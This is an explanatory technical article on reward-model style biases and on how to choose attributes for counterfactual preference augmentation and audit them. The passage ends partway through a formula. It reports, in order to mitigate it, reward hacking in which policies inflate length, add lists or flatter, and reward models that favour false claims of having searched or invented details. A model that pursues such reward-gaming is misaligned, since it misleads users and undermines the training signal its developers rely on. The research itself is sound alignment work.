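# Choosing which stylistic attributes to vary in counterfactual preference augmentation

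## What style-varied preference pairs are and why the attributes must be chosen

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to prompts. Developers train it on judgements, by people or by another AI, about which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to train a language model or to choose among that model's responses. Reward models often learn to score style as well as quality, and give higher scores to long answers, bulleted lists, confident wording or flattery whether or not the answer is good.

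Counterfactual preference augmentation is one remedy. A developer rewrites responses from the training data to change one style attribute, then adds the rewrites to the data so that the attribute stops predicting which response wins. A style attribute is a feature of how a response presents its content, such as length, list formatting or hedging, that a writer can change while keeping the content roughly the same. Each rewrite targets a particular attribute, so the developer has to decide which attributes to vary.

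### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and train a reward model on it, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot.

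Counterfactual preference augmentation starts from preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, trains its reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, with one pass over the human preference data.

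A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices. If r(chosen) and r(rejected) are the two scores, then

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.31. Had the annotator chosen the other response, the probability would have been 27% and the loss 1.31, and training would have changed the scores much more. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Anything the two responses share therefore cancels out, and training can teach the model to reward any feature that differs between them, including style.

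### How the scores steer a policy

Developers use a reward model's scores to train a language model, called the policy, or to select among its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) writes the quantity to maximize as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

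The ideal policy under this objective takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. We can therefore calculate the effect of a style bonus in the reward model. If the reward model gives lists 1.39 extra points and β is 0.5, the odds of a list over an equally good answer in prose go up sixteenfold. Practitioners often set β far lower, which makes the effect larger. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.02 in its main experiment.

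In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. This also amplifies a modest bias. If one sample in five contains a list and the list bonus outweighs every other difference between the samples, a response with a list is selected whenever at least one sample contains a list. With N = 16, the chance of that is 1 − 0.8^16, or 97%, so the share of outputs with lists rises from 20% to 97%.

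### How a list becomes a shortcut

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the five attributes it studies with the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One answer might be a single line of prose about feeling better, and another a numbered list covering the heart, bones and mood. An annotator might pick the list because it covers more ground, but the label records only which answer won. Raising the score of either complete answers or numbered lists therefore lowers the training loss on this pair.

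A single pair like this does little harm, but a pattern of preferring responses with lists across the whole dataset is a problem. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork, an open preference collection used to train many reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite a range of 56% to 63% across open datasets for how often the longer response is preferred.

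Liu and colleagues point out that if 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Bradley-Terry training would make such a model give the longer response a fixed bonus of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39 points. The equivalent bonus for lists, at 65.5%, is 0.64. Real reward models also respond to content, so their bonuses will differ from these. More data of the same kind may not help. Liu and colleagues show that in the extreme case where quality and an irrelevant feature always rise and fall together, a model that rewards quality and a model that rewards the feature fit the labels equally well.

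A reward model can learn the shortcut from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with about 71,600 preference pairs, removed every response with a list, and trained a reward model on the rest. On test pairs identical except for the list, the model scored the list version higher 51% of the time, which is close to neutral. When they added roughly 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which the list version always won, the figure rose to 77.5%.

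The shortcut can override correctness. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the Skywork data and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in plainer and richer styles. The model ranked pairs correctly 87.6% of the time when the right answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 42.4% of the time, worse than chance, when the wrong answer was.

During training, a policy quickly learns to exploit such a weakness because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, changing the format of a response is easier than improving its content. Bullet points fit almost any answer, so an update that adds them raises scores across topics at once, while a correct fact about blood pressure improves only one answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the policy earns high scores from the reward model but does poorly by the standard those scores were supposed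 to represent.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, measured how answer length changed when they trained models with a current reward model and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. On one chat benchmark, Qwen3-8B's average answer grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. When they scaled down the reward for longer responses, the model scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the higher score did not require longer answers. On a second benchmark, ordinary training lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 33.9 while its average answer grew from 737 tokens to 1,993.

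### Rewriting a rejected answer

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the bias by deleting pairs with bold text or lists from a dataset that still had its formatting, which meant discarding 57% of the pairs. The bias went away, but accuracy on the harder chat questions of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, dropped from 71.4% to 64.4%.

Augmentation keeps the existing data and adds to it. It uses counterfactual pairs, each consisting of a response and a rewrite that differs from it, as far as possible, in only one attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues look for preference pairs in which neither response shows the attribute. They have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the attribute, for instance by padding the response out or turning it into a list. They then add a new pair to the training data, with the rewrite as the rejected response and the same chosen response as in the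 original pair.

For the exercise question, the chosen answer might explain in prose how exercise lowers blood pressure and the risk of diabetes, while the rejected answer says in one sentence that exercise is good for the heart, bones and mood. The rewrite puts the rejected answer's three benefits in a numbered list. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.0, the rejected one 0.2, and the list version 1.4.

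| Training pair | Score, chosen | Score, rejected | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Added, with the rejected answer as a list | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

The added pair exposes the bonus for lists. Training pushes on the score gap with a strength of one minus the probability in the table, which is 0.60 for the added pair and 0.31 for the original. It can reduce the new loss by crediting the chosen answer's better content or by shrinking the bonus for lists. Across many added pairs on unrelated topics, the list is the common feature.

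Out of 1,000 pairs in which only one response has a list, a 65.5% rate means that the response with the list is preferred in 655 pairs and rejected in 345. Adding 310 pairs in which the response with the list is rejected would make the counts equal, and the presence of a list alone would then not predict which response is preferred.

Developers can label an added pair as a preference, as here, or as a tie. Training on a tie pulls the predicted probability towards 0.5. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses ties for pairs whose differences should not matter.

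Because the list loses in every added pair, too many of these pairs could teach the reward model to penalize lists. Efforts to stop reward models from favouring long answers have already overcorrected in this way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on short and padded versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems. An older model scored the padded versions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, scored them lower and sometimes even ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. A developer who assumed that every reward model favours long answers, and trained against that bias, would have made those newer models worse.

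### Why somebody has to choose

Each attribute adds work. The developer needs a way to detect it in existing responses, which is trivial for length but takes a prompted language model for something like vagueness. The developer must also write a rewriting instruction, generate the rewrites, and make some comparison with human taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs for every attribute they studied.

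The rewrites also need checking, because a language model asked to change one thing tends to change several. In the sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues give for length, the short answer is that exercise strengthens muscles. The long version also adds jargon, such as "muscular fortification", and more facts, mentioning jogging, a daily duration and the hormone cortisol. A reward model trained on many pairs like this one will learn something about length, jargon and the number of facts, with no control over how much it learns about each.

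Attributes overlap in ordinary text too. Long answers contain more lists, and perhaps more hedges, because they have room for them. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this overlap makes it dangerous to correct one attribute in isolation, since the policy may then shift to a related one that still earns reward, which they call bias substitution. So a developer has to look at combinations as well as single attributes, and the number of combinations grows fast, with 20 attributes making 190 pairs.

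Some stylistic attributes deserve part of the reward they receive. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so a reward model that ignored style would fail at part of its purpose. Numbered steps, for example, help someone follow a recipe. Hedging is an even clearer case. Fein and colleagues hold that a reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, and a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one. A model trained to ignore hedging could not score answers this way.

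The list of candidate attributes also has no natural end. Liu and colleagues mention bold type, emojis and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:", and add that developers cannot observe every such feature, let alone control for each. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the irrelevant attributes of an answer are unknown and far outnumber the ones that determine its quality. They criticize methods that use a fixed list for this reason, and their own method doesn't use one. A developer who does use a list has to accept that it will be incomplete, and that lengthening it adds expense and new chances to do damage.

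The attributes a developer chooses to vary form the augmentation set. To choose them, the developer needs to know where to find candidates, how to tell whether a particular reward model overvalues an attribute compared with human readers, and what researchers have already measured about length, formatting, hedging, tone, agreement with the user and the wording of refusals. The developer must then decide which candidates are worth the rewrites and which to leave alone because they carry too much real information. Two further questions are what happens to the attributes nobody varied once the corrected reward model is in use, and whether training can do anything about the ones nobody thought of.

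## Drawing up a list of candidate attributes

A developer can draw candidate attributes from earlier papers, complaints about models in use, statistics of the preference data, and automated search. Attributes missing from one source may appear in another. The list can be much longer than the final augmentation set because candidates are only suspected problems, which an audit then checks. The audit measures how often the reward model prefers the version with more of the attribute (the skew rate) and how often it disagrees with most people (the miscalibration rate). It only covers attributes on the list, so including an unnecessary candidate, which wastes one measurement, is better than omitting a relevant one.

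### What earlier papers list

The quickest way to start is with a published list. Bharadwaj and colleagues study the five attributes they illustrate with the exercise question. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, count five format-related features so they can suppress the neurons that track them. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, use seven attributes to edit a reward model's final layer without retraining it. They also test their method on JudgeBiasBench (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose taxonomy of biases in AI judges includes seven attributes under superficial quality.

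| List | Attributes | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Length, structure (lists), jargon, sycophancy, vagueness | GPT-4o rewrites responses to add the attribute, and people judge a sample of the pairs |
| Shinoda and colleagues | Length, paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks, bold text | Number of characters; number of paragraph breaks; share of the response's tokens that also occur in the prompt; number of exclamation marks; number of double asterisks |
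| Liu, Miao and colleagues | Length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, sycophancy | A text measure for each, plus controlled rewrites for all except hedging |
| JudgeBiasBench, superficial quality | Length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | A set of ready-made rewritten responses for each |

Only length appears on all four lists. Similar names can cover different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues use "structure" to mean lists, while Shinoda and colleagues count bold text and paragraph breaks but not lists. Liu, Miao and colleagues separate length from verbosity, by which they mean unnecessary detail or repetition. A long answer full of facts the user needs would be low in verbosity.

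Counting takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a count of asterisks doesn't distinguish useful emphasis from decoration. Rewriting can vary attributes that have no obvious count, such as flattery, but it also introduces unintended changes. For verbosity and emojis, Liu, Miao and colleagues subtract the effect of a matched control rewrite, and they reserve one internal dimension for changes common to all their rewrites.

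Agreement between lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers borrow attributes from one another. Liu, Miao and colleagues chose attributes reported in earlier work, including that of Bharadwaj and colleagues. Shinoda and colleagues also relied largely on known biases, although they took one, overlap with the prompt, from research on language-understanding tasks. Researchers had documented that models comparing two texts in those tasks rely on shared words as a shortcut.

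### Complaints and preference data

A user complaint shows that some people dislike an attribute, and it may concern something no paper has measured. But users can complain about a policy only after developers have trained and released it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) argue in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* for examining the reward model directly so that developers can fix problems earlier. A complaint also doesn't identify the cause of the problem. Fein and colleagues note that the starting policy, the training algorithm and the sampling method may also contribute to a bias, in which case new preference pairs might not help much.

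Some biases in a reward model draw no complaints because the policy never writes in the style they affect. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy think these biases are still worth knowing about, since it is hard to predict whether further optimization will lead the policy to write that way.

Developers can find candidate attributes in preference data before any training by comparing how often a feature occurs in chosen and rejected responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for lists. They can also search without naming features in advance, as *UNMASK* (2026) did when it recovered length and formatting from the labels of RewardBench 2, a preference benchmark.

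Such statistics describe the labels, not the reward model trained on them. A feature may predict the winner because good answers tend to have it. A rare feature may also affect the model more than its frequency suggests. For example, a few hundred pairs gave Zhang and colleagues' reward model its preference for lists.

An attribute can look harmless on existing benchmarks because they often contain too few pairs that test it. Shinoda and colleagues report accuracy separately for RewardBench pairs in which the preferred response has less bold text than the other. Across three reward models and several corrections, accuracy is always either 100% or 66.67%, which is what a set of three pairs would produce.

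### Searching with a language model

Automated search looks for candidate attributes in the reward model's scores. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy count an attribute as a bias if versions of a response with it receive higher reward on average than versions without it, but a judge prefers the versions with it less than half the time. They use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in place of human judges.

They search one topic at a time, using prompts that language models generate from 20 handwritten topics, because a preference may exist only in some contexts. The reward model they studied, Skywork-V2-8B, led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, it favoured bold text but none of the six other format features they tried. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. The search then runs as follows:

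1. Several open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and suggests attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward-model biases, because the researchers didn't want it to repeat known ones from its training data. A further prompt groups the roughly 256 suggestions by meaning and keeps one from each group.
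3. A rewriting model produces two versions of each answer, one with the attribute and one without, and tries to change little else. The reward model and the judge each compare the versions.
4. The search keeps the candidates that best combine high reward with low approval from the judge. A language model writes variations on them, and the search returns to step 3.
5. The survivors face new prompts and rewrites by three models from different companies, so that one rewriter's habits are less likely to explain the result. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything that people would not find undesirable.

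The automated search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them were confirmed on a final set of unseen prompts. The 17 included ending with "Hope this helps!", adding a "Notes:" section to the documentation inside code, putting three spaces between words, and claiming to have carried out a search. The last is a false statement, not a stylistic attribute. Automated search returns whatever the reward model wrongly favours, so a developer has to sort the results before using any of them for style augmentation.

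The triple spaces show why the search needs several rounds. One sampled answer contained a typo, and the language model suggested spelling errors as an attribute. Spelling errors lowered the reward by 0.40 points on average, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The one after that, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91, although the judge preferred the spaced version only 22% of the time. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, and the judge preferred them 3% of the time. A search that discarded every attribute that lowered the reward would have dropped spelling errors and never reached the spacing attributes.

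Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also compared searches that proposed the same total number of candidates. Five rounds with four variations each worked better than three rounds with eight, and a single broad round did worst. They ran each version only once, so the ranking is tentative.

To find out what the search overlooks, they planted biases in a reward model for openings such as "Sure", for section headers and for lists. The first step could suggest the planted preference for such openings even when heavy noise in the scores almost hid it. Across the planted attributes, it did best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the attribute and a fair share did not. If every model does something, or none does, the language model has no contrast to detect. The search would also miss a bias that the judge shares with the reward model, because the judge would not flag it.

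### Testing an explanation in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to read a single pair of responses scored by a reward model and suggest behaviours that could explain the difference in score. A second model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. A suggestion passes only if the edits raise the lower score and reduce the higher one.

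In one of their examples, the prompt gives the sentence "FM systems are used for entertainment" and asks what is used for entertainment. The suggested behaviour is to mention the source of the information before answering. The lower-scored response was just "FM system". Adding "According to the statement" raised its score from −1.82 to −0.62, and deleting that phrase from the higher-scored response lowered its score from 2.27 to 0.86, so the suggestion passed both tests. But the first edit, though small, also changed "system" to "systems", which fits the question better.

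The explainer first learns to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. It then trains on the test results, with suggestions that passed both tests as the preferred outputs. He et al. evaluated it on three reward models, using 300 new response pairs and three suggestions per pair. In the best case, 48.4% of the fully trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, up from 32.3% before the second stage of training. In the worst case, 38.0% passed. For GPT-4o, the pass rate was 35.0% to 38.1% when it made its own suggestions, and 19.2% to 23.1% when it chose from a fixed set of broad attributes from Jiang et al.

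Any movement in the predicted direction counts as a pass, however small. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of suggestions would still pass both tests. The fixed set did no better than this chance rate, and passing both tests is only modest evidence about any single suggestion. The evidence is stronger when the same behaviour passes across many pairs.

A pass also shows only that the reward model responds to the behaviour, which may be desirable. The 15 general preferences that He and colleagues found in RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, include breaking a process into ordered steps and correcting false premises. To isolate biases, they kept only suggestions that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model had disagreed with the human choice. From 50 pairs, they identified six bias mechanisms for RM-Mistral-7B. They illustrate each with a rewrite of the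 same short reply, "You can expect around 70% accuracy", to a user whose model previously reached 68%.

| Mechanism | What the rewrite changes |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the estimate in a second sentence |
| Polished prestige style | Uses more formal words, such as "anticipate" and "approximately" |
| Contextual mirroring | Begins by restating the earlier 68% and the expected improvement |
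| Scope broadening | Adds that other metrics, such as precision and recall, are worth considering |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate |

Padding, polish and assertiveness resemble verbosity, jargon and confidence, which are on the published lists. The other three attributes are not on those lists under any similar name.

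He and colleagues then had GPT-4o inject these mechanisms into rejected responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do. A second GPT-4o call checked that the mechanism was present only in the rewrite and that the chosen response was still better. For RM-Mistral-7B, they made 500 attempts for each of six mechanisms, and about a quarter of the attempts produced usable pairs, 775 in total. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and fine-tuned the reward model on the mixture. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

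The table gives accuracy (%) on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to several kinds of reward hacking, and on JudgeBiasBench.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
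| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The comparison with ordinary data is needed to avoid overestimating the benefit of the targeted pairs. On RewardHackBench, RM-Mistral-7B gained 8.5 points with the targeted pairs and 6.0 with ordinary data alone. Targeting mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where the gains were 5.5 and 1.1 points. Skywork, which started with higher scores, gained almost nothing from targeting on either benchmark. On JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, RM-Mistral-7B fell from 63.5% to 62.2% with targeted data and to 61.6% with ordinary data.

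For RM-Mistral-7B, targeted data beat ordinary data in RewardHackBench's categories for broken reasoning, sycophancy and off-topic answers, but did worse on surface features (83.3% against 86.4%) and very slightly worse on style. Perhaps the targeted pairs mainly taught the reward model to attend to content, because the preferred response in every pair had the better content. If so, the exact choice of mechanisms may have mattered less than the construction of the pairs. He and colleagues did not compare different sets of mechanisms, which would have tested this.

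### How narrow an attribute should be

The six rewrites also show that a broad attribute can cover several different changes. Padding, mirroring, broadening and the confidence estimate each lengthen the original six-word reply to between 18 and 24 words. A word count would measure all four only as added length, but a reader might welcome a reminder of the earlier result and still object to a sentence that repeats the estimate. If a developer tells a rewriting model to make responses longer, which of these changes it makes depends on the model. If it mostly pads, the reward model could learn to ignore padding but still reward responses that restate the user's context.

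"Restating the user's context" is a better target for a rewrite because an editor can identify the words involved and delete them without changing the answer. He and colleagues rely on this by having a language model pick out short phrases that express the behaviour before each edit. The rewriter then uses them to guide the edit. Two AI judges rated how minimal and successful the edits were on a ten-point scale. Removals made this way averaged 9.3 and 9.2, compared with 8.0 and 8.4 for removals without the marked phrases. The overlap measure of Shinoda and colleagues could serve as a quick first check for this attribute, since a response that restates the prompt tends to reuse its words.

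Broad labels can also combine features that have opposite effects. Fein and colleagues found that an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure" lowers a response's reward, while He and colleagues found that a precise-looking confidence range can raise it. An attribute called "hedging" that included both might show almost no average effect.

A very narrow attribute, such as ending with "Hope this helps!", covers only one closing phrase, and each such phrase would need its own rewrites and checks. It may also be one case of a broader attribute. For prompts about invented events, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search picked out brief, uncited quotations attributed to a named official. They then tested a broader description, covering any specific false detail about the event. It raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the false version only 16% of the time. When a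 search returns something oddly specific, it makes sense to test a broader description before settling on the wording.

It is therefore reasonable to list the broadest attributes that a single instruction can change cleanly and that move the reward in the same direction on most kinds of prompt. By that standard, "restating the user's context" is a good candidate. "Length" probably needs splitting into narrower attributes, even if the developer keeps word count as a general check. List formatting may need a note about the kind of prompt, given how Skywork-V2-8B treats how-to guides.

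*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025) that shows how much a short list can leave out. Teams had to uncover 52 hidden reward-model biases, and some failed even after tens of hours of work. The organizers had invented the biases and tied them to particular contexts, so none of the general lists above would have included them. The *Diff Mining* method, which compares a model's word probabilities before and after fine-tuning, found words related to about a third of the biases.

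### The writing style of particular models

Resemblance to the writing of particular language models is a candidate attribute that is hard to turn into a rewriting instruction. Fein and colleagues found that reward models score responses partly by this resemblance, an effect they call model-style reward sensitivity. It may arise because much preference data consists of text by a few model families, so a reward model can learn to recognize their habits.

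To measure it, they ask how predictable a response is to one language model compared with others. For a prompt x, a response y and a language model m, they calculate

s_m(y) = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y),

Δs_m(y) = s_m(y) − the median of s_p(y) over the other language models p.

The first quantity is high when the response is easy for model m to predict. Subtracting the median removes the predictability shared by all the models, such as that of a common phrase. The difference is high for text that is unusually typical of model m. Fein and colleagues calculated this difference for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 responses to real user prompts, then correlated it with the scores of five reward models.

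The average absolute correlation was weak, between 0.08 and 0.12 depending on the reward model. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. Squaring these suggests that resemblance to one model's style accounts for roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks responses. Content may explain part of this correlation, since a model's typical phrasing and its typical choice of facts go together.

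A developer can ask for a response without its bullet points, but no particular word or sentence makes a response sound like Qwen. Fein and colleagues describe the signal of a model's style as entangled with content and dependent on the prompt, which makes a simple correction unlikely to work. If GPT-4o rewrote a response "in the style of Qwen", the result would also carry some of GPT-4o's own habits. Fein and colleagues advise developers to consider model style when they curate preference data and when they choose which reward model to use with which policy.

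The same problem affects rewrites for every other attribute. In the training pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues and of He and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response, so a reward model trained on thousands of such pairs could learn to penalize GPT-4o's phrasing along with the attribute. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy guard against this in their measurements by rewriting both versions of each response and by using three different rewriters in the final checks. A developer could take the same precautions with training pairs, but this would require roughly twice as many rewrites.

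## Auditing a reward model for each candidate

An audit compares a reward model's preference for an attribute with the preference of human readers. For each candidate, the developer

1. chooses prompts whose answers could plausibly have more or less of the attribute,
2. has a language model write two versions of an answer to each prompt, one with more of the attribute and one with less,
3. discards pairs in which too much else changed,
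4. scores both versions with the reward model,
5. asks several people which version they prefer, without telling them which attribute is under test, and
6. compares the two sets of choices.

Rewriting responses and collecting human votes account for most of the cost. Looking for the bias in existing responses is cheaper but often gives the wrong answer.

### Why existing responses are not enough

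Comparing the average scores of ordinary responses with and without an attribute can mislead a developer about the attribute's effect. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which strongly negative responses also tend to contain typos and sloppy formatting. The comparison then mixes the effect of these flaws with the effect of negative sentiment, so a reward model can appear to penalize negativity even if its scores don't depend on sentiment. Collecting more responses of the same kind doesn't help, because the negative ones will still tend to have the same flaws.

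Statistical adjustment helps only partly. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, first for each feature alone and then with other features in the same regression. The last column uses about 127,000 of the votes.

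| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

Lists look important in the first column but almost irrelevant in the last, where their effect is no longer statistically significant. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that the data cannot cleanly separate the effects of features that usually occur together. A regression also adjusts only for measured features.

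The problem affects reward models as well as voters. Reber and colleagues examined several of the top models on RewardBench and found much larger effects for length and complexity when they simply compared averages than when they used their own rewrite-based method. They suggest that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. One of the models, NCSOFT, was designed to correct biases in an earlier model, including a bias towards length. They estimate that it improved less on length than it first appeared, and that it may have begun to penalize complexity.

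### Rewriting twice

Rewrites let the developer choose which attribute to change, but the language models that write them also make changes nobody requested, such as correcting typos. If the developer measures the attribute's effect by comparing the reward model's scores for an original response and its rewrite, the measurement also includes the effect of the corrected typos.

Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), first adds the attribute to a response, then removes it from the result. It compares these two rewrites with each other and leaves the original out. For a prompt x, a response y without the attribute and a reward model r, the effect on one response is

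δ = r(x, add(y)) − r(x, remove(add(y))).

If the response already has the attribute, the order is reversed:

δ = r(x, add(remove(y))) − r(x, remove(y)).

The average of δ over many responses estimates the attribute's effect on the reward. Any correction the rewriter always makes now appears on both sides and cancels out.

To test this, Reber and colleagues used whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review, beginning "It wsa great to see", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. A second rewrite restored the opening "It was" but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6, so RATE's estimate for this review is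 zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from single rewrites got worse as typos became more common, while RATE's stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The method gives unbiased estimates if the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the attribute, and if their effect on the reward score adds to the attribute's own effect. Typo correction plausibly meets the first condition. Length often doesn't, because a model tends to add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and cut them when asked to shorten it. The second rewrite doesn't cancel these changes.

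Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE for their audit, and one of their examples shows the same difficulty with vagueness. The prompt is a question about how researchers in natural language processing have studied the generation of clarification questions. The specific answer is continuous prose that discusses models such as BERT. The vague one is a bulleted list of eight labelled points with little detail in each. Their instructions kept the length of the two answers roughly equal, but not the format. A reward model with a strong bias towards lists might score the vague answer higher because of its layout alone.

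Direction also matters because a reward model may respond more to gaining an attribute than to losing it. Reber and colleagues therefore recommend deciding which effect is relevant. Counterfactual augmentation usually adds an attribute to rejected responses that lacked it, so the effect of adding is more useful here. In the best case reported by He and colleagues, 65.3% of suggested behaviours raised the score when added and 58.6% lowered it when removed, but only 48.4% did both. About 27% therefore worked in only one direction, though some of these may be chance results.

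### Choosing prompts and checking the pairs

A prompt is useful only if the attribute can matter for it. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 prompts for each of their five attributes. For length, lists and jargon, they sampled single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare model answers. Sycophancy requires a user who has expressed a view, so they generated questions containing an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they wanted questions that need precise answers, so they took 78 research questions about natural language processing from an existing dataset and generated 22 more.

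This choice makes an effect easier to detect but limits where the result applies. The vagueness figures are weak evidence about requests for a broad overview, where the user may want a general answer. None of the prompts came from longer conversations, and Bharadwaj and colleagues note that sycophancy in particular may differ there. A developer should sample prompts from the tasks the policy will perform and report results separately for each kind of task.

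The prompts should also come from outside the reward model's training data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models overgeneralize simple cues such as length, then memorize the training pairs that violate them. On unfamiliar pairs, they still reward the cue. An audit on training prompts could therefore show little length bias in a model that favours long answers on new prompts.

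The instructions for rewriting responses need as much care as the prompts. To vary length, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the response longer and change nothing else, which left GPT-4o to decide what to add. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of how to combine the verdicts of AI judges, sets stricter conditions for its counterfactual pairs. Its instruction for shortening a review is to remove only redundancy and filler, and to keep every fact, number, name and claim. *VoirDire* also sets limits on word overlap and length for each type of rewrite, which a program can check.

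A developer can extend such checks to the other candidates. Counting words, list items and bold phrases in both versions of every pair would have flagged the bulleted answer in the vagueness example. The developer could discard flagged pairs or report the result with and without them.

Reading a sample of the pairs also helps. For "structure", Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the answer "more structured", which could add headers and bold text as well as lists. For the second structure rewrite, their appendix mistakenly prints an instruction about removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, since that instruction would have left the list in place, but anyone who reuses the prompts will need to correct it.

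### Skew and miscalibration

Suppose the audit has N pairs for attribute p. Let Δs_i be the reward model's score for the version with more of the attribute in pair i, minus its score for the version with less. Let H_i be 1 if most of the human voters prefer the version with more of it, and 0 otherwise. The indicator 1(Δs_i > 0) is 1 when the reward model prefers that version and 0 when it doesn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues define two rates:

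Skew_p = (1/N) Σ 1(Δs_i > 0)

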